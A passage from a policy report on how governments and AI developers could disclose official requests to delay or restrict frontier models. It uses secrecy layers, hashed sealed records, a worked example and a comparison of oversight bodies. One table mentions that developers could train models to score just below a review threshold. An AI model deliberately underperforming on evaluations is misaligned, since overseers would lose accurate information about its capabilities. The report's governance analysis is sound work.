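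Officials also worry about facts that are harmless individually but revealing together. Suppose a notice reports that officials restricted a model because it could exploit industrial software. A separate table shows that six power companies joined the access list that week, and a manufacturer then issues an urgent update for its power station controls. Neither official document names a product, but an attacker who reads all three knows to look for a flaw in those controls. Lawfare warns that language models make it easier to piece such facts together, because they work by inferring missing words from context. An official who reviews one document at a time could easily miss the connection.

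### The case for narrower secrecy

Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, accepts that officials should not share anything that would help someone launch an AI-powered cyberattack. He thinks "specific, targeted restrictions" can prevent this without hiding the whole process. He sees no justification for withholding the definition of a covered model, the meaning of "state of the art" or the evaluation criteria. Neil Chilson makes a similar distinction and told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark. De Mooy would let officials classify specific technical findings, but not "the existence, duration, or outcome of the process itself".

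Londoño's "criteria" probably covers too much, because it could include the exact test score at which officials would step in.

*Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (2016) proposes a comparable division for surveillance, in which agencies publish their whole procedure for collecting data and keep only the details of particular investigations secret. This division suits the AI framework, which is a set of rules, but is harder to apply to a single intervention, because the fact that officials have restricted an unannounced model may itself be sensitive.

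Officials weakened their own claim that nothing could be separated when they answered the lawsuit, because they had to publish an index of the records to justify withholding them. The index shows that the government sent labs 28 messages about trusted partners between 25 June and 17 September, but it names none of the partners. Officials also withheld the framework under an exemption for classified information, although The Next Web had reported in August that it was not classified. They may have classified it since, but if releasing it would cause grave damage, it is odd that it was unclassified when they finished it.

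Saying too little also causes problems. On 2 December the NSA called the AI companies' cryptographic discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In a statement the same day, the NSA and two other agencies said they had found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. The agencies did not identify the affected standards. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes the speculation that followed, including fears that banks would be vulnerable within days or weeks.

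Three days later, the companies explained that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards and were not an immediate threat. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. They still didn't name the weakened standards, which left some room for rumours, but naming them would have shown rival mathematicians which standards to attack. Officials could have published and withheld much the same facts on 2 December, in one statement instead of two.

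Almost any fact could help reveal a secret when combined with others. Officials should therefore be able to withhold a fact for this reason only if they write down, in the sealed record, which other facts an attacker would use and what the attacker would learn.

### Sorting a decision fact by fact

Suppose an official writes, "On 2 March the NSA asked Acme to hold back its new model because testers used it to break into Borealis routers." The sentence contains the date, the agency, the developer, the action, the kind of danger and the maker of the routers. If Acme has already announced the model, only the router maker's name clearly needs protection, and perhaps for just a few months. Marking the whole sentence secret would also hide the other five facts.

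Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) asked agencies to state what proportion of each withheld document was secret and how the secret material was spread through it. The question comes from a 1977 appeals court ruling, and officials could usefully ask themselves the same thing. They can remove the secret material if it is all in one paragraph, but should write a new summary if it runs through every sentence.

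For each fact, the official then writes down what harm its release would cause, to whom, and for how long. For example, the official might write that criminals could use the flaw against hospitals until the hospitals install the update, probably by June. Writing only "national security" would leave out all three details. Embarrassment to an official should not count as harm, and a commercial loss should justify a short delay at most.

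The answers determine which of four layers the fact belongs in.

| Layer | Who can read it | What belongs there | When the secrecy ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public at once | Everyone | Facts that people can already see, or that an attacker could not use | Immediately |
| Public after a delay | Everyone, after a stated date or event | Facts that are dangerous only until someone fixes a flaw or announces a product | On that date or event, with a fixed latest date |
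| Cleared overseers only | Members of Congress, inspectors and judges who have the necessary access | Test scores, thresholds, intelligence sources | When a yearly review finds no remaining harm |
| Technical staff only | The testers and engineers who need it | Working attack code, test questions, prompts that defeat safeguards | When nobody could use it any longer, if ever |

Overseers rarely need attack code to judge whether a restriction was reasonable. But they should know that the code exists and who holds it, and be able to send an independent expert to examine it. Otherwise officials could hide weak evidence by calling it technical.

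Before publishing a notice, officials should give the draft to a tester who has not seen the sealed record. The tester should try to work out the withheld facts from public information, with help from a capable language model. If the tester succeeds, officials should move the fewest facts needed to prevent this to a more restricted layer.

The sealed record should also state who made each decision, when, and when the secrecy expires. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes how US courts forget many of the surveillance orders they have sealed, so that temporary secrecy becomes permanent. To obtain one, a member of the public would have to discover that it existed, confirm that the seal had expired and ask for it. Judge Stephen Smith proposed a public cover sheet for each order, stating how long it is sealed and why.

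An intervention notice can serve the same purpose if it lists the kinds of fact officials have withheld and an expiry or review date for each. A fact whose release is delayed should become public automatically on its date, without anyone having to request it, unless a named official renews the secrecy in writing.

### Redactions, delays and annexes

Blacking out words is a poor way to hide a fact, because the length of the gap and the words around it give readers clues. Writing a more general sentence is usually better. "The model took over Borealis routers without a password" could become "Testers used the model to take control of widely used network equipment." The new version is still true, and specific enough for the developer or an outside expert to dispute.

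When a fact is dangerous because of an unpatched flaw, officials should withhold it until a patch is released and people have had time to install it, since attackers can study an update to find the flaw it fixes. Thirty days after the patch's release would be a reasonable starting point, with longer periods for equipment that is hard to update.

Judging by Anthropic's figures, a delay tied only to patching might never end. Officials therefore need a deadline, such as 180 days after the intervention, by which they must either publish or explain in the record why they are renewing the secrecy. If a manufacturer has abandoned a product, publication may be the only way to persuade customers to disconnect it.

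A classified annex is the part of a report that only people with security clearance may read. It lets officials give overseers the test results and intelligence behind a decision without writing two unrelated accounts. In the public part, officials should disclose that the annex exists and describe its subject in general terms. Someone who has read both parts should still find the public one accurate. For example, if the annex shows that testers were unsure whether an attack would work, officials should not write publicly that the model "can" carry it out.

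### What a hash can prove

Officials can publish a cryptographic hash of a record on the day they seal it, so that readers can later check whether anyone has rewritten it. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one comma produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to write another document that gives the same one. When officials release the record months later, anyone can run the function on it and compare the result with the published string.

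*Can the Government Compel Decryption?* (2022) compares this kind of commitment to a locked box. Nobody can read or change the message inside, but whoever has the key can open the box in front of others.

Hashing the record does not by itself keep it secret, because outsiders could guess the contents of a short record. Suppose the record gives only the developer, the kind of request and the day. With five developers, four kinds of request and 365 days, there are 7,300 possible records. A laptop could hash them all in less than a second and find the one that matches.

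To prevent this, officials add a long random number to the record before hashing it, as *Trust but Verify* (2021) explains. If *m* is the record, *r* the random number and *H* the hash function, they publish *H*(*r*, *m*) and keep *r* with the sealed record. If *r* is 256 bits long, it has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, which is too many to try. When officials release *r* and *m* together, readers can compute *H*(*r*, *m*) and check that it matches the published hash.

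Officials can hash each fact separately if they plan to release them at different times. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) applies this idea to countries' declarations about their weapons. It also shows that opening some fields in one declaration can reveal information about earlier declarations. Officials therefore need to check what the facts reveal in combination before every release, not only before the first notice.

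A working system for publishing some details while keeping others secret already exists for software flaws. Anthropic's public ledger of these flaws had 7,349 entries on 2 November. Each entry initially shows only a hash and a date. Once Anthropic has reported the flaw to the software's maintainers, it adds the discovery date, status and severity. It names the project and the type of bug only after the disclosure window closes. If Anthropic withdraws an entry, the hash stays in the ledger.

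Keeping withdrawn entries visible prevents an official from writing two versions of a record, publishing a hash of each, and later revealing only the more flattering one. A government register should allow only one numbered entry per intervention and show every correction.

A matching hash shows only that the record has not changed since officials published the hash. They could have written a false reason in the original record. Readers also cannot tell whether the register is complete, because an intervention that nobody logged has no hash. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone cannot make a log match real events. A separate account from the developer would be a better check on both problems.

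Anthropic warns that the commitment dates in its ledger come from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the hash. Readers of a government register should therefore rely on the date when an outside archive first copied the hash. An inspector should also hold a copy of the record and its random number, because if officials lose or withhold the number, nobody else can check the record against its hash.

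With a few AI interventions a month, inspectors with clearances could read every record, so a register probably needs no cryptography more elaborate than plain hashes. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park, 2017) describes a system in which officials could prove that a secret record follows secret rules without revealing either. Frankle and colleagues designed a system that lets courts calculate totals without any judge disclosing a case, but it had to work for about 900 federal judges.

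### A worked example

Suppose a developer called Larch has announced that it will launch a new model, Larch 4, on 9 March. On 1 March, government testers discover that the model can find flaws in software that water companies use to control their pumps. It finds 14 previously unknown flaws in a product made by a company called Borealis and writes working attacks for three of them.

On 2 March the Office of the National Cyber Director telephones Larch and asks it to limit the model to 40 vetted organisations, 31 of which are water companies. Larch agrees. Officials file the full record the next day and publish a notice on 4 March.

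Borealis patches the three most dangerous flaws on 1 April. Larch adds safeguards against this kind of request and releases the model to everyone on 20 April. Borealis patches the other 11 flaws on 10 June.

| Fact | Harm if officials published it on 4 March | Layer | Release date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, developer, model and date of the request | None; customers would notice the changed launch | Public at once | 4 March |
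| Action requested, with no legal authority claimed | None | Public at once | 4 March |
| General reason: the model finds unknown flaws and writes working attacks | Slight; people know that other models can do this | Public at once | 4 March |
| Number of organisations with access | None | Public at once | 4 March |
| Danger to water companies | Attackers could search the companies' software until they had installed the patch | Public after a delay | 1 May |
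| Borealis's name and its three most dangerous flaws | The same, with a precise target | Public after a delay | 1 May |
| Names of the 40 organisations | Readers could work out which industry was in danger | Public after a delay | 1 May |
| Total number of flaws | After the first patch, attackers would know that 11 remained | Public after a delay | 10 July |
| Test scores and the threshold for a review | Developers could train models to score just below it while the tests remained in use | Cleared overseers only | None set; yearly review |
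| Intelligence that a foreign group was studying Borealis | The group could identify the source, perhaps for years | Cleared overseers only | None set; yearly review |
| Attack code and the prompts that produced it | Anyone could use them against unpatched pumps | Technical staff only | None planned; yearly review |

The public notice on 4 March could read:

> On 2 March the Office of the National Cyber Director asked Larch to limit Larch 4 to 40 vetted organisations, and claimed no legal authority for the request. Government testers had used the model to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. Officials will publish the affected industry, the product and the organisations' names 30 days after the supplier fixes the most dangerous flaws. They will publish the total number of flaws 30 days after the supplier fixes the rest. They will publish all these facts by 29 August unless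 a named official renews the secrecy in writing. They have also withheld test results, intelligence and technical material, and will review that decision each March.

Under the usual rule for access lists, officials would have named the 40 organisations when the model went on general release on 20 April. But 31 of them are water companies, and the check for combined facts would show that the list reveals the industry, so officials should withhold the names until 1 May. They do not need to hide the number of organisations or the restriction itself, but they should also withhold any breakdown of access by sector until that date.

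On 4 March officials also publish a hash of each sealed entry. When they release the reason on 1 May, a journalist can use the hash to check that they recorded it in March and didn't think of it after the patch.

The delay harms water companies outside the group of 40, because they can't tell from the notice that their pumps are at risk. The government could warn them privately and suggest that they disconnect the pumps from the internet. A warning sent to hundreds of utilities might leak, but attackers would then learn of the danger at about the same time as the companies, which is better than the companies learning last.

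### The small-number problem

If Larch had not announced its model, officials might have withheld the developer's name as well, but keeping a name secret is hard when there are only about five frontier developers. We assume that officials intervene a dozen times a year.

Reporting bands borrowed from surveillance law would be useless here. Even the government's total number of interventions would stay within a band of 0–499 until officials intervened more than 40 times as often.

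Exact monthly counts can reveal too much. If 12 interventions fall at random across 12 months, on average between four and five months will have exactly one. Readers can match a month's only intervention to whichever developer has just postponed a launch.

Even the index in the Protect Democracy case, which lists 28 messages over 12 weeks, allows this kind of guess. The earliest message is dated 25 June. OpenAI began its GPT-5.6 preview the next day, and Lutnick partly lifted the Mythos restrictions that evening. A reader might reasonably connect the 25 June message with one of these events. However, the index is a poor guide to the number of interventions, since several messages could concern the same model.

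An annual total of 12 interventions is safer, because readers cannot match it to a particular week. Officials could also publish how many of the 12 concerned release, access or infrastructure. Splitting each kind by developer would undo the protection, because five developers and three kinds of decision make 15 categories, many of which would contain one intervention or none. Companies' own reports can also expose other companies. If four of the five developers publish figures that add up to ten, readers can work out that the other two interventions involved the fifth.

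The main problem with annual totals is that they are nearly useless to anyone affected. From a total of 12 interventions, a customer who lost access to a model cannot tell which one was responsible or whether the government had a good reason for it.

Delayed case notices give people much more information, because officials publish the complete notice, including the developer's name, once the model has launched or the danger has passed. The delay protects sensitive information, so it works as well for one case as for a thousand. A notice published after six months is too late to change the decision, but people can still use it to judge the officials who made it. If a developer abandons the model and never announces it, officials should still publish the notice by the latest date, describing the model in general terms if its name would reveal commercial plans.

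Officials could also ask the developer whether it agrees to be named immediately. Naming it does little harm when it has already told its customers about the request, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. But a developer that depends on officials for its next approval may give whatever answer it thinks they want. Refusing can also identify a developer. If four developers always agree to be named and one never does, readers can infer which one an anonymous notice is about.

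The public should also be able to learn what its government did when the developer stays silent. The best arrangement is for the government to publish annual totals covering every intervention and a case notice for each one, with a delay only where the sorting procedure requires it. If officials have withheld a developer's name to protect its business, they should publish it sooner if the developer consents, and by the latest allowed date even if it refuses.

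## What the AI companies can report themselves

An AI developer knows about the requests it receives from every agency, while each agency may know only about its own. If officials and developers report separately, readers can check one account against the other.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic left out

OpenAI and Anthropic quickly told their customers about the June 2026 interventions, but neither gave a full account. The table compares OpenAI's launch post and Anthropic's two statements with what became public in other ways.

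| Subject | The company's public account | What came out another way |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of GPT-5.6 partners | OpenAI had told the government who was taking part | Officials would approve each customer (leaked memo) |
| Source of the GPT-5.6 request | The US government | Two White House offices (unnamed source) |
| First demand to withdraw Fable | A letter at 5:21 p.m. | A telephone call at 1 p.m. (unnamed source) |
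| Legal grounds for the Fable order | "National security authorities" | Two specific provisions (copies of the letter) |
| Repairs to Fable | A new classifier | Officials had rejected the first fixes (unnamed official) |
| Status after 30 June | Controls lifted | The Commerce Department may reimpose them (letter) |

None of these omissions made a company's statement false, but some changed its meaning. Altman sent the memo reported by The Information to staff one day before OpenAI published its post. A customer who read only the post could reasonably think OpenAI had chosen the partners itself and sent officials a list. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, OpenAI did not even disclose what kinds of organisations the partners were.

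Anthropic fairly complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, but the company's statement didn't mention that the letter cited a rule about foreign military intelligence. Anthropic was more open on 30 June, when it listed the offices it had worked with over the previous ten weeks, including the Treasury and the Office of the National Cyber Director. OpenAI could probably have named the offices behind its request just as safely.

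### Launch posts and system cards

A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests and safeguards. It is the best place for a full account of one intervention, because customers read it when deciding whether to use the model. But if officials stop a release altogether, there is no system card in which to report it.

Companies would need a rule for leaving out sensitive details. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, a plan for a law on safety reporting, would let developers redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety, as long as they identified and briefly justified each omission in the public version. The plan doesn't cover government requests, but the same rule would work for disclosing those.

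### Regular request reports and warrant canaries

OpenAI and Anthropic already publish periodic figures on government requests for user data, but a request to delay a model doesn't belong in that category. Google's reports on government requests to remove content are a better example to follow, because they describe some individual cases as well as giving totals. An AI developer could list every government request about release, access or infrastructure, including those it refused and those about models it abandoned. Such a report would come too late to help excluded customers, but it would show how often officials intervene.

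A warrant canary is a regularly repeated statement that a company has not received a certain kind of secret order. If the company receives one, it drops the statement, and readers can infer why. Apple wrote in 2013 that it had never received an order under section 215 of the Patriot Act, then left the sentence out of later reports. Reddit dropped a similar statement in 2016, and its chief executive would not explain why.

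The legal theory behind canaries is that the government can make a company keep quiet but can't make it lie. US courts have not properly tested this, and the government has stopped Twitter from reporting that it received no surveillance orders of certain kinds. A canary's disappearance is also easy to misread, since a cautious lawyer may have removed the sentence or an editor may have dropped it by accident.

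OpenAI and Anthropic could no longer truthfully write that no government had ever asked them to restrict a model. They could still state in each new model's system card that no government had asked them to restrict that model. If a card omitted the statement, that would suggest a secret order about the model, but would not show who issued it or why.

### What a gag or classification forbids

Companies don't need a canary for most government requests, because they may talk about them. An official's request for discretion doesn't create a legal duty of silence without a statute, a court order or an agreement. Anthropic, for example, was free to announce Lutnick's letter. The confidentiality rule for export licences restricts the Commerce Department but doesn't stop a company from describing its own licence.

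Classification rules are stricter. Employees with security clearances can't repeat intelligence from a secret briefing, though they can normally still tell customers that the launch date has changed. If the government classifies the request itself, they can't disclose the request either, and they may have to give a vaguer explanation or none. Britain's ban on disclosing technical capability notices is just as strict.

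Nondisclosure agreements are the larger risk for AI, because Executive Order 14409 provides for them in its voluntary review. They can reasonably protect test questions and the developer's own secrets. Congress should void any clause that stops a developer from reporting the existence, date and effect of a request. It should allow a security delay only where the government could delay its own notice.

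### Securities filings

On 1 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, the document that a US company files before selling shares to the public, so investors could not read it during that month's dispute. Reuters saw a prospectus before the company published one, and Business Standard ran the Reuters story, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), on 2 October. In the prospectus, Anthropic described the February order to federal agencies, the supply chain designation and the June export controls, and warned that similar actions could happen again.

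The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on 26 October. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* that about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages concern risks. Krudy (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* that the company sold its shares at $83 each on 18 November, raising $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

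Anthropic must now publish quarterly and annual reports, and disclose certain events within four business days. A government request about a model is not among those events. The company may choose to report such a request, but its obligation to do so usually depends on whether the request is material, meaning a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

Many requests would fail that test. Suppose a developer earns $100 billion a year, 10% of it from one model, and officials delay the next version of that model by two weeks. Even if the company lost all the model's revenue for those weeks, it would lose about $385 million, or 0.4% of annual sales. Accountants often use 5% as a rough first test, though a smaller sum can matter for other reasons. A request to drop one hospital from an access list would almost never meet the test.

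The test also gives different results for different companies. A delay that matters to Anthropic's shareholders might not matter to those of Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind and has many other businesses. OpenAI has no public shareholders yet but will probably list its shares next year, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

The main strength of securities filings is that investors can sue over misleading ones. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors continue a suit against Facebook for warning that user data could be misused when it already had been. An AI company could face a similar claim if it warned that officials "might" restrict its models when they already had.

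The Securities and Exchange Commission bars companies from including classified information in their filings. They instead file a statement from the responsible agency that the material is classified, so investors at least learn that something is missing. The commission also lets companies postpone reporting a cyberattack if the attorney general finds that disclosure would endanger national security or public safety. Requiring such a finding would be a weaker safeguard for AI interventions than for cyberattacks, because the attorney general might be protecting a decision by the same administration.

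### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Neither state's law on frontier AI requires a company to disclose that a government asked it to delay or restrict a model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model. The report covers the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators took part. A developer could therefore report a restriction that officials requested without disclosing their request.

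New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and, after amendments, closely follows California's law. Both laws require developers to report serious safety incidents, but a phone call from the White House does not count as one. California also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. A company might break that rule by presenting a government restriction as its own safety decision, but probably not by staying silent about the restriction.

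California could ask developers to add the source of each restriction to the transparency report. The federal government would probably object to a state requiring disclosures about national security. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the administration had already asked Congress to override state AI laws. A federal disclosure requirement would be less vulnerable to these challenges.

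In its June 2026 framework for regulating AI, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and have large AI revenues or research budgets. That threshold makes sense for expensive safety assessments, but a duty to report government requests doesn't need one, because a small company that receives no requests could say so in one sentence.

### Reasons to keep quiet

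Developers depend on the officials whose requests they would be reporting. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its public positions could lead to investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts or in visa decisions for its staff. A company that fears these consequences may decide that publicising a two-week delay isn't worth the risk.

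Anthropic's tone softened during June. On June 12 it wrote that the order did not meet its standard of a transparent and fair process. On June 30 it still argued that the jailbreak was minor, but it called the outcome constructive and said it looked forward to deeper collaboration. The company may simply have been satisfied with the result. It was also preparing a share sale, which Semafor had reported was adding to the pressure on its negotiators.

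Early clearance is valuable too. Ram Varadarajan, a security executive quoted by SecureWorld, expects national security clearances to matter as much to an AI lab's valuation as its computing power. A developer that wants to advertise its model as government-reviewed will not want customers to know that officials rejected the first version. And a company cleared before its rivals has little reason to complain about how long reviews take.

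OpenAI criticised the process in its launch post but did not respond when Cybersecurity Dive asked why it had complied. A legal duty to report would make such questions easier to answer. A developer could tell an annoyed official that it had no choice, and officials could not single out one company for a disclosure required of every company.

### Blaming the government for a delay

A developer may also exaggerate the government's role. If it delays a release because its safeguards are unfinished or it is short of chips, telling customers and investors that officials asked it to wait sounds better than admitting it wasn't ready.

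OpenAI's launch post shows how hard it can be to separate a company's reasons for limiting a release. OpenAI said it was phasing the release because of the government's request and its own uncertainty about the model's abilities, and that the preview would test whether the safeguards blocked legitimate work. It also planned to restrict a faster version of the model at first because capacity was limited. Altman's claim that OpenAI had planned an open launch could still be true, but customers can't tell how much of the wait was due to officials.

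The most useful extra fact a developer can report is what its launch plan was before officials made their request. A developer in the voluntary review already has to give the government a planned release date, because the 30-day review period runs up to that date. If the company later blames officials for a delay, readers can check its claim against the planned date. For other requests, the developer should keep a dated copy of its release plan.

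### A standard disclosure for system cards

Every developer should use the same sentences in the same order, so readers can compare models and notice a missing answer. A developer that has received no requests needs only one sentence: "No government has asked us to change this model's release, access or infrastructure." That sentence would also serve as a warrant canary for the model.

For the invented Larch 4, which officials asked its developer to limit to 40 organisations, the disclosure on the planned launch day could read:

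> We had planned to release Larch 4 to all customers on 9 March. On 2 March the Office of the National Cyber Director asked us by telephone to limit it to 40 vetted organisations. The office claimed no legal authority and mentioned no benefit or penalty. We agreed, and had no other reason to limit access. No government has asked us to change the model's safeguards. We are withholding the organisations' names and industries for security reasons until 29 August at the latest, unless officials renew the secrecy. This request is number 14 in the government's register. We will update this statement within two business days of any change.

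Larch should have to correct this statement quickly if it is wrong. Anthropic's proposed framework would give companies 30 days to fix a violation, which may be reasonable for a safety plan but is longer than the whole GPT-5.6 preview.

### Matching the two reports

The register number lets anyone compare the company's report with the official's. If Larch reports a request and can't find a number for it, an official has probably failed to file. If the register contains a request that Larch left out, the company needs to explain the omission.

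Suppose both sides update their reports when Larch 4 goes on general release on 20 April.

| Field | Government's notice | Larch's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Asked for a limit of 40 organisations | Officials also rejected three organisations that Larch had proposed |
| Safeguards | No changes requested | Officials asked for new safeguards before general release |
| End of the request | 8 April | 20 April |

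The first two differences suggest that officials left something out, although Larch may have treated a casual remark as a demand. The last difference counts against Larch, which launched the model to everyone 42 days late and attributed the whole delay to the government. According to the notice, only the first 30 days were due to the request. Either nobody told Larch that the request had ended, or the company needed another 12 days for its own reasons. Emails and call records from 8 April should show which happened.

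Each side should file before seeing the other's account, or the two may agree on a convenient version. If officials need to check Larch's statement for secrets, an inspector should receive the original first. The publisher should then mark the differences, give each side five business days to explain or correct them, and keep the original entries visible.

Readers already compare such accounts by hand. On 1 July, Alberto's *Fable is Back* set excerpts from Anthropic's post beside excerpts from Lutnick's letter. Anthropic's promises included computing power for government research and work on a shared industry standard. Neither was among the three commitments that Reuters had described from the letter. If both accounts had used matching fields, each side would have had to state which promises were conditions of lifting the order.

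The two sets of reports can also help estimate how many requests neither side disclosed. Biologists use the same method to estimate fish populations, by marking and releasing one catch and then counting the marked fish in a second. If officials report *G* requests, companies report *C*, and *M* appear in both sets, the estimated total is *G* × *C* ÷ *M*. Suppose officials report 12, companies report 10, and 8 match. The two sides have disclosed 14 different requests and the estimated total is 15, so about one is missing from both sets.

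That estimate assumes that one side's silence does not make the other's more likely. But both sides will often want to hide the same embarrassing request, so the true number is probably higher. The estimate is also rough because there are so few cases. If an official and a developer agree to say nothing, there may be no mismatch to find, and the request will come out only if an insider talks or leaks a document.

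## Oversight behind closed doors and penalties for not reporting

Someone outside the office that acted needs to read the government's files to find unreported requests and to check facts that officials may properly keep secret, such as test scores and intelligence. The US government already had an office that understood frontier models and published some of its findings, but officials told it to stop in June 2026.

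### The testers who stopped publishing

CAISI had published research on security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while they implemented Executive Order 14409. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among those who gave the instruction, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the Journal's story. The centre would keep testing models for the government's own use.

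The instruction came amid growing concern that people could misuse models like Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. That concern may justify withholding results about an unreleased model. It is a weaker reason to withhold results about a model anyone can download, because attackers can test the model themselves and businesses need to know about its flaws.

Three days after the Journal's story, Lutnick restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kessler later pointed to CAISI for the evaluation of the risks, but by then CAISI could no longer publish findings that might have explained the order.

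Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 30 June. In the letter (Office of Sen. Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026), he argued that open findings help other researchers and steer businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. He supported the NSA's role in testing and asked officials to allow publication "to the extent possible", which left them free to decide that no publication was possible.

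The centre had still not resumed publishing when the Associated Press looked into it in November, according to ABC News. The reported reason for the pause was weaker by then because the White House had finalised its testing framework in August (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). If the instruction had had an end date, someone would have had to decide whether to extend it.

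The centre's leadership has also been unstable. Officials hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. The two former officials who described the staff's informal reporting to the White House spoke anonymously because they feared repercussions for people still working there.

An intervention register would not include a White House aide telling a tester to soften a finding, because nobody has asked a developer to do anything. The centre should therefore log every outside instruction to change, delay or withhold a finding, and send the log to an inspector.

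The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June, would establish the centre in law (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*). That would make it harder to abolish. But DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the commerce secretary would appoint the centre's director. An official who restricts a model could therefore also choose who assesses it. A fixed term for the director and a legal duty to publish would do more for the centre's independence.

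### Who could read the sealed records

Four kinds of overseer could check what the public can't see, including the classified annexes to public reports.

| Overseer | Access | Independence from the president | AI expertise | Power to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | Broad, with subpoenas, but split between committees | High, though the majority party sets priorities | Low; few technical staff | Strong; intelligence committees must follow a release procedure |
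| Inspectors general | Nearly all records in their own department | Moderate; the president can dismiss most of them | Varies by department | Strong, except for classified findings |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Most agencies' records, but limited for intelligence | High; only Congress can remove its head | Moderate; it has a science and technology team | Strong, except for classified findings |
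| Cleared outside reviewers | Whatever a law or contract gives them | Depends on who appoints them and grants clearances | Potentially the highest | Usually limited to what officials approve |

Members of Congress don't need security clearances, but their staff do. A letter like Budd's has no legal force, but a committee can compel officials to appear and produce documents. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Lutnick is due before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December. They expect many more hearings and subpoenas once Democrats take control of Congress in January. Because control of Congress changes, any confidential notice should go to a committee's senior minority member as well as its chairman.

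Congress also splits oversight among committees. The intelligence committees oversee the NSA, while the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees oversee export controls. Each committee could see only part of a request that involved both the NSA and BIS.

The intelligence committees can vote to release classified information, and if the president objects, the full House or Senate can decide. The House committee used its procedure in 2018 to release a memo about the surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser. The president did not object, so that case did not test whether the full House would overrule him.

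Inspectors general work inside departments, investigate waste and misconduct, and normally publish their reports. Their formal access is excellent, but the secretaries of defence, homeland security and the Treasury can stop some investigations on national security grounds, though Congress must be told. Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

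The bigger weakness for AI releases is that no inspector general covers the White House. The request to limit GPT-5.6 reportedly came from two White House offices, so the Commerce Department's inspector general could have examined CAISI's tests of the model but not the request.

The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, can obtain some White House records, but it has struggled to do so. In 2002 it sued to learn which companies and lobbyists had met with Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force. A judge dismissed the case because the agency had not suffered the kind of injury needed to sue. In 2017 Congress confirmed the agency's right to sue for records, but the agency still can't sue for records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence. GAO reports often take a year or more, so the agency is better suited to checking whether a register is complete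 than to settling a dispute over a launch.

Outside reviewers could bring the technical knowledge that the other overseers lack. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees surveillance, has a panel of technology advisers. An American panel of five or six specialists with security clearances could read the government's test results and judge whether they supported a restriction. Its members should not hold shares in AI developers or expect to work for one soon. This condition would rule out many of the best candidates.

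The executive branch controls security clearances and can revoke them to punish critics. In April 2025 Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA who had contradicted him about the 2020 election, and ordered the suspension of clearances held at the security company where Krebs worked. Earlier that year he had dismissed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes, leaving the board without a quorum.

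Private auditors would not fill this gap. According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, but those auditors will examine companies, not the government. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have the Commerce Department license private organisations to assess the largest developers. These organisations would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry, but Commerce could revoke their licences, so they would be poorly placed to criticise the department.

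The best solution would be a special inspector general for AI interventions, with access to every agency involved and to the White House offices. Congress created similar posts for the 2008 bank rescue and the reconstruction of Afghanistan. The White House would probably resist by claiming executive privilege, and the president could dismiss the inspector. The GAO should therefore also audit the register every year, and both offices should be able to consult the panel of specialists.

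### What the bills would make officials disclose

Most of the disclosure rules in the July FRONTIER Act apply to companies. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an outline of the bill, calls it "a visibility bill at heart". The largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks and submit to independent audits, according to *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

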